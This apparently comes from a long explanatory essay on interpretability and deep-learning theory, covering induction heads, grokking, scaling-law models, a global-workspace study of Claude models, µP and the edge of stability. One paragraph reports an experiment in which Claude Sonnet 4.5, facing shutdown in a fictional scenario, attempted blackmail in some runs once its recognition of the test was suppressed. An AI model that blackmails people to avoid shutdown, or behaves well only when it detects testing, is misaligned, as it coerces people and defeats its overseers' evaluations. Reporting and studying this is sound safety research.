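The best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a language model reads the nonsense words "zib tor lam zib". It can't have memorised what follows "zib", but it can predict "tor" as follows:

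1. In an early layer, a previous token head copies information from each word to the word after it. The activations at "tor" now also record that "zib" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "zib" looks for an earlier word with the record "zib came before". It finds "tor".
3. The induction head copies "tor" forward, which raises the probability that "tor" comes next.

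Step 2 uses the result of step 1, so an ordinary model needs at least two attention layers to do this.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads provide much of a model's *in-context learning*, meaning its ability to predict text better after reading more of the same document. They measured this ability by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a document from the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference grew quickly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed nearly constant. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the otherwise smooth loss curve had a visible bump. In models with a single layer, the difference did not jump.

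Olah thinks induction heads probably also explain a lump in the original 2020 scaling curves, where models go from one layer to two. The lump would be the kind of exception to a macroscopic law that he hoped a microscopic theory could explain. But Kaplan's team had already published the lump, so nobody predicted it from the circuit.

The causal evidence is best for small models. Olsson's team deleted attention heads one at a time and found that, in small attention-only models, most of the in-context learning depended on the induction heads. They also changed the architecture so that a head could take the previous token into account without help from an earlier layer. Models with one layer then made the jump too, and models with two layers made it sooner. I think the mechanism is enough to explain these results, because the team used it to decide what to change, and the change affected the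 jump, which is visible in the loss of the whole model.

For small models that also have ordinary neurons, the deletions were less conclusive. For the largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence was mostly that induction heads and the jump appear together, so something else that forms in the same period could be responsible for much of the ability. The measure also differs from the usual meaning of in-context learning, which is picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that learning from examples in this way depends mainly on a different kind of head, especially in larger models, although many of those heads start out as induction heads during training.

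### Modular addition

Researchers have explained a more puzzling event more completely by studying a small network that learns arithmetic. In *grokking*, a network learns its training examples perfectly, fails on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly succeeds. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

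They found that the network turns addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 + 5 is a turn of 270 degrees followed by one of 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, and combines two of them with a familiar identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

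It uses a similar identity for the sine, then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when *c* is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

With one value of *w*, the wrong answers next to the right one score almost as well. Adding a second wave that turns five times as fast helps a lot. For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, the scores of the nearest answers are:

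| Answer | Slow wave | Fast wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers, a single wave would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda's team studied used five waves, and a formula made of these waves accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

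Knowing the algorithm let the researchers track its development during training in two ways. They removed everything except the five waves and calculated the loss to see how well the algorithm worked by itself. They also removed only the five waves and calculated the loss on the training examples to see how much the network still relied on memory. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the rotation algorithm, and both measures changed steadily while its accuracy on new examples stayed poor. Then it discarded the memorised answers, because training also penalised large weights, and its accuracy on new examples rose sharply.

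The jump was therefore the end of a gradual process that the ordinary loss didn't show. This is a very good explanation, but Nanda's team got the five waves from the finished network, so someone who had never seen such a network grok could not have used their measures to predict the jump. Modular addition also has a neat mathematical solution that a person can recognise. Even for this task, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes to the network or its training can lead it to learn a different algorithm.

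### A scaling law from separate skills

Induction heads form quickly but leave only a small bump in a smooth loss curve. Perhaps the smooth parts of the curve also consist of sudden events, too many and too small to see. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of scaling laws. They call the pieces of knowledge or skill that a network learns *quanta*, and make three assumptions:

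- A network has either learned a quantum or not.
- It learns the most frequently useful ones first.
- The frequencies follow a power law, so that the *k*-th most common skill is useful on a fraction of examples proportional to k^−(a+1), for some positive number *a*.

Suppose that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. After the network has learned *n* skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it lacks. For large *n*, an integral gives a good approximation to that sum:

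Σ_(k>n) k^−(a+1) ≈ ∫_n^∞ k^−(a+1) dk = n^−a / a

So the remaining loss falls as n^−a. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the loss falls as N^−a.

Data works differently, because few training examples involve the rare skills. Suppose a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. Out of D training examples, about Dp_k involve skill *k*, where p_k is its frequency. The rarest skill the network can learn is skill *n*, for which Dp_n = τ, so *n* grows as D^(1/(a+1)). The loss, which scales as n^−a, therefore falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

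With a = 1 and τ = 100, the numbers are:

| Skills learned | Removable loss that remains | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 16,400 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 65,800 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 263,000 |

Doubling the number of skills roughly halves the remaining loss, but requires twice as many parameters and four times as much data. The exponents for how loss scales are therefore 1 for parameters and ½ for data.

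Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits, out of 100, contain an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned most subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly, about as predicted. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure.

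It is much harder to tell whether language has that structure. In the Pythia family of language models, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083 for the first six sizes, but the seventh didn't fit the trend. Michaud's team found that the loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular size, while on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta, but acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. They also had only one training run for each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

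They then tried to count the quanta. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they worked out how each weight would have to change to improve the prediction, and grouped tokens whose changes were similar. Many groups made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. If the theory is right, group sizes should fall off with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and the team found the rough agreement encouraging.

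This agreement is a very weak test of the exponent. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to a = 0.24, but given the uncertainty, a could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the loss would take about 33 million times as many parameters if a is 0.04, and about five times as many if a is 0.44. The grouping method also assumes that each token depends on a single quantum, which the team thinks is probably unrealistic.

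The relation between the two exponents offers a sharper test, but the result depends on whether the original or corrected Chinchilla constants are used. The constants published in 2022 had an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, from which the theory predicts 0.34/1.34 = 0.25 for data, fairly close to the published 0.28. The corrected exponent for parameters is 0.35, from which the theory predicts 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quanta model can be accurate about parameters but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to training time, so the two exponents are equal. This fits the corrected values better, though the paper doesn't claim that the domino model fully describes scaling.

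Michaud and colleagues had treated the skills as independent, but suspected that a model with dependencies between them would be more realistic. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) develop such a model in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. In their theory, the next skill a network learns is the one with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity. Demand is the fraction of examples that require the skill, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network has already learned. For example, x⁸ may be difficult to learn directly but easy once the network can square a number, because squaring x three times gives x⁸.

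They tested this on artificial tasks, some of which used the answers to others as inputs. When a composite task appeared about as often as the simpler one it was built from, networks learned the simpler one first. When the composite task appeared five times as often, they mostly learned it first, by a more direct route. So how often each task appears can change the order in which a network learns them, and perhaps the parts it uses, even if it ends up with the same abilities. Predicting a large model's abilities would therefore require knowing its data as well as its circuits.

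### A scaling law from superposition

Interference between features, rather than missing skills, may be the main source of loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) starts from toy models of superposition. When superposition is weak, the model represents only the most common features, and the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do, much as in the quanta model. When superposition is strong, the model represents far more features, but their directions overlap, and the resulting interference causes the loss.

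How much the features overlap depends mainly on geometry. Two random directions in *m*-dimensional space have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, which is 0.001 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.0005 for 2,000. So when superposition is strong, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the model's width, almost regardless of how common each feature is. The paper reports that real language models have strong superposition and match this prediction quantitatively.

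A rough calculation shows why the idea is attractive. If a developer makes a model wider and deeper in the same proportion, the number of weights, N, grows roughly as the cube of the width. A loss that is inversely proportional to width then falls as N^(−1/3), which is close to the corrected Chinchilla exponent for parameters, 0.35. The calculation doesn't require measuring how often any skill is used. But developers don't all scale width and depth together, and the argument covers model size but not the amount of data.

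The quanta model implies that training on data in which rare skills are much rarer would change the exponent for model size, whereas strong superposition implies that the exponent would stay almost the same. Both explanations could also be partly right, if a model loses some accuracy through interference and some because it hasn't learned certain skills.

Neither theory yet predicts scaling exponents reliably in realistic cases. The quanta model needs a frequency exponent, which researchers have inferred mostly from the scaling law the model is supposed to explain. The superposition account does better on this point, but to be useful in practice it would have to predict how a new architecture or dataset scales before anyone trained the models. Developers can't yet use either theory in place of a grid of small training runs.

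### Structures larger than a circuit

A theory could also explain a whole network's behaviour through structures larger than a circuit but smaller than the full model. Biologists study hearts and lungs as well as cells, and Olah asks whether neural networks have anything like organs. He had some evidence from vision models, where similar neurons tend to collect in the same branch when a network's layers divide into branches. The pattern broke down in later layers, and superposition has made such structures much harder to find in language models.

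In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a large structure in the company's Claude models. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. On that theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. The team looked for representations with a similar function in the models. They took no position on whether the models have experiences.

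Their method is the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates what words an activation makes a model inclined to say, either immediately or later. A tiny change to the activations *h* in one layer changes the activations in the final layer, and calculus gives the size of that effect. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying *h* by J and then applying the model's own last step for turning activations into words gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Averaging across contexts matters because a direction that favours "spider" in many contexts is much more likely to be a general way of representing it than one that happens to lead to the word in a single odd context.

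Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the model answered "6".

On 50 such prompts, a swap produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8", in which case both swaps should work at the same depth.

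Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these directions affected the answer more than the rest of the representation did. They built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could describe and a remainder. The first part contained only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28% of prompts, and on 6% when the team prevented the concept from re-entering the workspace.

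The most interesting experiments separate tasks that use the workspace from tasks that don't. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model evidently used another representation of the language for writing.

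Suppressing the ten strongest workspace directions at each position, across many layers, had a similarly uneven effect. The model performed about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a text. On problems that required an unspoken intermediate step, heavy suppression reduced its accuracy almost to zero. It did much better at maths problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it could then read them in its own output.

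This kind of result is more useful than another explanation of a single prompt, because it helps predict which kinds of task will fail together. But it only partly supports working up from small parts. Gurnee's team started from the words a model can output and averaged over many contexts, without first cataloguing features or tracing circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reasonably claim it as an example of the higher-level research they recommend.

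The small parts were useful afterwards for checking that the model's weights support such a workspace. In the middle layers, neurons amplified workspace directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. The team also found a small set of attention heads that copy workspace content between positions. With these heads intact, when the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations and asked what it noticed, it reported the concept 54% of the time. Deleting the heads reduced that to 9%, while deleting the same number of random heads from the same layers didn't reduce it.

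One experiment bears on whether a model will behave the same way outside a test as inside one. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and could blackmail him over an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it said that the scenario was a test. After the team removed workspace directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. It still refused in the great majority, often because it considered blackmail wrong. The result doesn't predict how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real company, but it shows that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

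The lens has directions only for concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. Swapping one concept for another also often fails. Across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language, the ordinary swap worked in 76 of 192 trials. It did best with countries and badly with small numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

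The network's workspace is also less like the brain's than the name suggests. Neuroscientists think signals looping back between brain regions sustain the human workspace, but a transformer has no such loops while it computes a single token. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, discuss the parallel in detail in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions.

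The most serious gap for predicting behaviour is that Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace, and can't tell in advance whether a given task will need the workspace. A harmful behaviour might run automatically after enough training, as writing Spanish does, and never appear in the lens.

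## Theories of training that average over the parts

Some theorists want a theory of neural networks that resembles the gas laws and describes how averages and totals, such as the loss, change during training. In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that such a theory is already emerging and proposed calling it "learning mechanics". Mechanics studies how forces move objects through space, and gradients similarly move a network through the space of its possible weights during training.

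Researchers can record every weight at every training step, but so many weights interact that Simon's group thinks a microscopic theory tracking individual parameters in a practical system "seems all but hopeless".

Averaging over the parts conflicts with circuits research less than it seems to, because features and circuits are summaries too, and nobody who studies circuits in a large model wants to follow every weight. The two fields disagree about which summaries to use. Interpretability researchers look for ones that a person can name, while researchers in learning mechanics look for ones that obey simple equations.

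Simon and colleagues want their theory to have seven qualities:

- *Fundamental*: it starts from how training works and eventually explains its own assumptions.
- *Mathematical*: it makes exact statements about quantities.
- *Predictive*: simple experiments can check it.
- *Comprehensive*: it covers training, internal representations and final weights in one picture, but leaves out most of the detail.
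- *Intuitive*: it makes deep learning less mysterious.
- *Useful*: it reduces trial and error and supports work on safety.
- *Humble*: it is explicit about where it stops working.

They think a theory with all seven would be "paradigm-setting", and offer five lines of evidence that one is emerging. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and they get useful results by treating networks as infinitely large. Some aggregate quantities obey simple empirical laws. Theorists can also separate the effects of some *hyperparameters*, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Finally, different networks share certain behaviour. This last line is probably the weakest, because the evidence for shared representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. The empirical laws are solid, but no theory yet reliably predicts the exponents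 of the best-known ones, the scaling laws.

### Which patterns a network learns first

If every neuron only adds up its weighted inputs, with no nonlinear function afterwards, a network with two layers of weights can only compute a linear function. Its training is still nonlinear because the weights in the two layers multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), by Andrew Saxe and colleagues, gives an exact formula for how such a network learns.

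The training data contain separate patterns, called modes, each of which links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. In data about living things, a strong mode might distinguish animals from plants, and a weaker one might distinguish fish from birds. The data determine each mode's strength, *s*. How much of the mode the network has learned so far is *u*, which starts near zero.

For a single mode, the network comes down to two weights, *b* in the first layer and *a* in the second, with u = ab. Take the error to be ½(s − ab)² and let gradient descent move in very small steps, measuring time *t* as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Then

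da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

These equations keep a² − b² constant, so if the two weights start out equal, they stay equal. In that case a² and b² both equal *u*, and

du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

Saxe's team assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights line up with the modes. Under those conditions, each mode follows this equation independently of the others.

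While *u* is small, learning is slow, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. It then speeds up, and finally slows down again as *u* approaches *s*. If *u* starts at u₀, it reaches half of *s* at

t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀) / 2s

With u₀ = 0.01, this gives t = 1.32 for a mode with s = 2 and t = 2.30 for one with s = 1. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned:

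| Time | Strong mode (s = 2) | Weak mode (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 7% |
| 2 | 94% | 36% |
| 3 | over 99% | 80% |
| 4 | over 99% | 97% |

A network with one layer of weights follows the equation du/dt = s − u. If it starts from zero, it learns half of every mode by t = 0.69, however strong the mode is, so the two-layer network learns the strong mode first only because it has a second layer.

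Here, a theorist can work out the order of learning from the data before training starts. This is a better kind of prediction than the one for modular addition, where Nanda's team needed the finished network to construct their measures of progress. This order may also help explain why networks do well on new examples. If the strong modes are mostly real patterns and the weak ones mostly noise, a network will learn the real patterns first.

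This approach is limited because nobody uses linear networks for difficult tasks. A linear network can't even determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Saxe's team compared their formula with a nonlinear network and cautioned that how well the results carry over depends on the problem. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions first, but concede that no general solvable model covers both nonlinear functions and nonlinear training.

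### Very wide networks

Physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming infinitely many particles, and the law works well for an ordinary bottle of gas. Theorists similarly study networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer. A network's behavior in this limit depends on how its output is scaled.

Suppose the output is the sum of *n* weighted activations, divided by √n. Changing one weight by 1 then changes the output by about 1/√n. A gradient step moves each weight by about 1/√n, so each contributes about 1/n to the change in the output, and the *n* contributions add up to about 1. With 10,000 neurons, the output changes substantially even though each weight moves by only about 0.01. As the network gets wider, the individual movements shrink towards zero.

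Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues called this kind of training "lazy". Because the weights hardly move, the output depends on them almost linearly, so theorists can calculate what the network will learn and predict its error on new examples. But the network's hidden activations also hardly change, so it never learns to detect anything it couldn't detect at the random start. Lazy networks therefore often need more training examples than real networks do.

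The alternative is to divide by *n* instead of √n and raise the learning rate to compensate. Each weight then has to move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, and the hidden activations adapt to the data. Theorists call this the "rich" or feature-learning regime. Simon's group compares the two regimes to bending metal, where a small force stretches the metal without changing its internal structure and a larger one rearranges the atoms.

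The difference also appears in small networks. Simon's group repeated an experiment of Chizat's in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss fell but the weights barely moved. An interpretability researcher looking for the teacher's features would find them only in the first network. So a single number chosen before training can determine whether a network contains features to find, and a falling loss doesn't show whether it does.

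### Transferring the learning rate

The rich limit has helped developers choose learning rates for large networks. The best learning rate normally changes with the size of the network, so a developer who tunes it on a small model can't copy it to a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues used the theory of wide networks to solve this problem.

The Adam optimiser, for example, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001 and a neuron has 256 inputs of about 1 each. If all the changes push the neuron in the same direction, one step changes its total by about 0.26. With 8,192 inputs, the total would change by about 8.2, which is far too much. Dividing the learning rate by 32, the ratio of the widths, brings the change back to 0.26.

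Yang's full rule, the Maximal Update Parametrization (µP), treats each kind of layer separately. With Adam, the learning rate for hidden and output layers shrinks in inverse proportion to width, while the rate for the layer that reads the input stays the same. The output weights start smaller than usual, and attention layers use a different scaling. The aim is for every layer to keep learning at a similar pace as the network gets wider.

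In the standard set-up, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier changed by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly in the widest. With µP, the same rate was best at every width. Yang's team then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for that size of GPT-3, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run. The published results came from another team's model, so better settings may not explain the whole improvement.

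Chinchilla's developers also experimented on small models and extrapolated, but they needed hundreds of runs to learn how the best choices changed with scale. µP gives developers a reason to expect a small experiment to be informative. In an interview with Imbue, the AI company that funds his work, Simon compares this to building a scale model of a bridge, which is useful only if the engineer knows how stresses change with size. He says developers used the method widely around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that some form of it is now part of how they think about scaling.

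However, researchers disagree about why the method works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training in realistic cases, including language models. They attribute the later stability to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. They argue that µP mainly keeps the early steps small, and that developers could largely replace it with a different schedule for raising the learning rate at the start.

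Later work only partly agrees. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which µP helps mainly early in training and needs adjustments to weight decay to keep working. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that hyperparameters transfer reliably in some very stable set-ups without weight decay, and that weight decay couldn't fix an unstable one. So weight decay is evidently only part of the explanation, though it may well be a major part in large language models.

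The dispute matters because learning-rate transfer is the best practical success of learning mechanics. If a rule works for a different reason from the one that led people to it, it may fail unexpectedly when someone changes the training method. The proof also applies only as width goes to infinity, and Simon and colleagues admit that it doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well at practical widths.

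### The edge of stability

A learning rate can also be too high for the shape of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly ½ax², where *x* is the distance from the bottom and *a* is the curvature. The slope is *ax*, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes *x* to

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

If *a* is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it on the other side. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5 and the distance halves at every step. At 210, the factor is −1.1 and the distance more than doubles in eight steps.

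A network has many weights, so the loss curves differently in different directions. The *sharpness* is the greatest curvature in any direction. Traditional theory implied that gradient descent could work only if the sharpness stayed below 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on 5,000 pictures with η = 0.01, using all the pictures at every step. The sharpness rose steadily to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth by growing amounts, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped, as the theory would predict. But the sharpness then stayed close to 200, and the loss kept falling in the long run despite frequent short rises. They found the same pattern with other architectures and tasks.

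Two further tests make a coincidence very unlikely. When Cohen's team cut the learning rate so that the limit rose from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300. They also trained with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With standard momentum, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the fraction carried over. If β is 0.9 and η is 0.01, the limit is 380. The sharpness levelled off at the predicted value for each setting they tried.

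This is an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, and theorists responded by extending the theory. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out why the swings don't keep growing. When the weights swing a distance *x* to either side of the valley floor, they add ½S*x*² to the loss, where S is the sharpness. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving along the valley to a place where S is smaller. The leftward and rightward swings cancel out, but the push towards lower sharpness depends on *x*², so it has the same direction on both sides. Large swings therefore reduce the sharpness until it falls below the limit, and then the swings shrink.

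*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into an equation for the average path, without the swings. The reasoning was informal, but the equation accurately predicted long training runs for several kinds of network. The paper also derived versions for optimisers that adapt their step sizes, such as RMSProp (Adam without momentum). In the equation for plain gradient descent, the loss along the average path always falls, so researchers can separate real progress from the jumps in the measured loss.

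The main weakness is that developers almost always train on small random batches rather than on all the data at once. With small batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, though the learning rate and batch size still influence it. Theorists also don't know why the sharpness rises. In one image classifier that Cohen's team trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to over 2,200. It is still unclear how sharpness relates to what a network has learned or how well it does on new examples.

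Sharpness, however, has an exact definition, so two teams that measure it for the same network on the same data should get the same number. The features in a dictionary have no such definition, and two teams could not expect the same agreement about them. The first result also led other researchers to a series of related problems, including training with momentum and with adaptive optimisers, much as Galileo's work on rolling balls led to Huygens's work on the pendulum.

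### Singular learning theory

A related programme, singular learning theory, starts from the fact that different weights can make a network compute the same function. In the two-weight network above, if the right answer is ab = 2, then weights of 1 and 2 work as well as 4 and 0.5, so the best solutions form a curve rather than a single point. Some solutions are surrounded by more weights that work almost as well, and the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory to describe how this affects learning.

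Two networks have one weight *w* each, and the loss is w² in the first and w⁴ in the second. To keep the loss below 0.0001, *w* must be within 0.01 of zero in the first network but only within 0.1 in the second. The width of the acceptable range grows as the allowed loss to the power ½ in the first and ¼ in the second. This power is called the *learning coefficient*, λ. A solution with a lower λ needs less precise weights, and in that sense is simpler. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much lower.

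Watanabe's theory is Bayesian, which means that it considers all possible weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data better. With *n* training examples, it favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss per example. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, while a more complex one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, their totals are about 1,192 and 1,461, so the simple one wins. With 100,000 examples, they are about 11,115 and 10,576, and the complex one wins. The switch happens at around 43,000 examples, and people who work on the theory compare it to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

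Researchers in *developmental interpretability* apply this theory to training, hoping that such transitions mark the points at which a network acquires new structure. In a 2025 paper, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues repeatedly estimated the learning coefficient while training two small transformers, one of them a language model. The estimates divided training into distinct periods, and changes in them coincided with changes in the models' behaviour and internal structure, including the formation of induction heads in the language model.

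This result is useful because an aggregate measurement showed when to look for a circuit. But Hoogland's team presented the link as suggestive, since two things can change together for other reasons. The theorem about data also doesn't automatically apply to stages of training, because gradient descent follows a single path and doesn't weigh every possible setting of the parameters as a Bayesian would. Simon and colleagues see the programme as sharing the goal of learning mechanics but using different tools.

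### Physics, biology and meaning

Simon's group thinks learning mechanics should be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals as its psychology. The group doesn't want learning mechanics to replace interpretability.

Simon and colleagues expect a mathematical theory of training to help interpretability research in two ways. Researchers in that field usually assume, for example, that features are directions, that circuits have particular locations in the network and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. The theory might derive these assumptions from the data and the training process, or identify the conditions under which they fail. It could also explain how circuits form. Biologists like to say that nothing in their subject makes sense except in the light of evolution, and Simon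 and colleagues think training could be as important for understanding the parts of a network.

Interpretability would in turn give theorists things to explain. They have already studied simplified models of how induction heads form and of why networks use waves to do modular addition. They are also trying to derive the arrangement of features from correlations in the data, which might explain why language models put the days of the week on a circle. Suppose the similarity between the contexts in which two days are mentioned depends only on how far apart the days are in the week, and falls with distance. Once we subtract what all seven days share, the two strongest patterns in the table of similarities are a sine wave and a cosine wave. A network that learns the strongest patterns first would then place the days on a circle in order.

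This is probably the most promising kind of cooperation, because the mathematics explains something that dictionaries of features only described. But the mathematics would produce the same circle for seven made-up words with the same pattern of similarities. Someone still has to look at the inputs to find out that the circle represents days, and at the rest of the network to find out whether anything uses it.

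Some of this gap is easy to miss because theorists and interpretability researchers use the word "feature" differently. Theorists who study wide networks agree only that feature learning requires the hidden activations for a given input to change during training. Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean something a network represents, such as a curve or the state of Texas. A theory could therefore predict exactly how much feature learning takes place without predicting what the network learns to represent. Similarly, two models can both have a sharpness of 200 even if only one of them knows the capital of Texas.

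Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They reasonably add that such questions are hard to treat mathematically in general, since nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. In Imbue's interview, Simon says it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

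Interpretability has so far depended less on learning mechanics than the comparison with physics suggests. Olah's team found curve detectors, and Lindsey's team traced how a language model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", without any theory of training. Biologists also learned a great deal about cells before they knew much about atoms.

The two programmes are also in tension over the finite size of real networks. Many theorists believe that a real network is a noisy approximation to an infinitely large one, and that its finite size mostly makes it worse. Simon's group calls this the Discretization Hypothesis and notes that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. But superposition is a consequence of finite size, because a network with unlimited neurons could give each feature its own neuron. Taking the infinite limit might therefore remove superposition, which is what makes a real network's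 parts hard to identify. The two ideas could still be compatible if superposition simulates a larger network, as Elhage's team suggested, but for now a theorist who wants to explain superposition has to keep the size finite.

### Doubts about whether it is useful

*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, praises the case for learning mechanics for being clear and open to challenge, but calls it a manifesto for a particular agenda. The reviewer thinks some theory will probably emerge but is much less convinced that it will be useful or cover most of deep learning.

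The reviewer's main complaint is that the applications of learning mechanics are weak. Researchers have mostly used it to explain facts that experimenters already knew and to generate more research in the same field. µP and similar rules are the notable exception, but the reviewer thinks people could have found them by experiment or with simple toy models. Deep learning engineers also told the reviewer that the academic theories had not been useful for large language models.

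The complaint that theory only explains known facts is fair for the edge of stability, where measurement came first. It applies less well to µP, because Yang's team derived the scaling from a theory of infinitely wide networks and then showed that it worked. The prediction is no less impressive if someone could have found the rule more easily, but Kosson's results raise some doubt about what its success confirmed. The engineers' reports are harder to reconcile with Simon's account of how widely developers used µP. Both accounts are second-hand, but Simon also counts AI companies' empirical scaling work as an early form of theory, which makes theory look more useful than it does under the reviewer's narrower definition.

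The review also argues that learning mechanics aims too low. Even if it succeeds, it won't identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because two models could have the same training recipe, loss and sharpness while only one conceals its misbehaviour. But Simon and colleagues hope to provide foundations for safety work, not to do the auditing themselves, so this is mostly an objection to calling the result *the* theory of deep learning.

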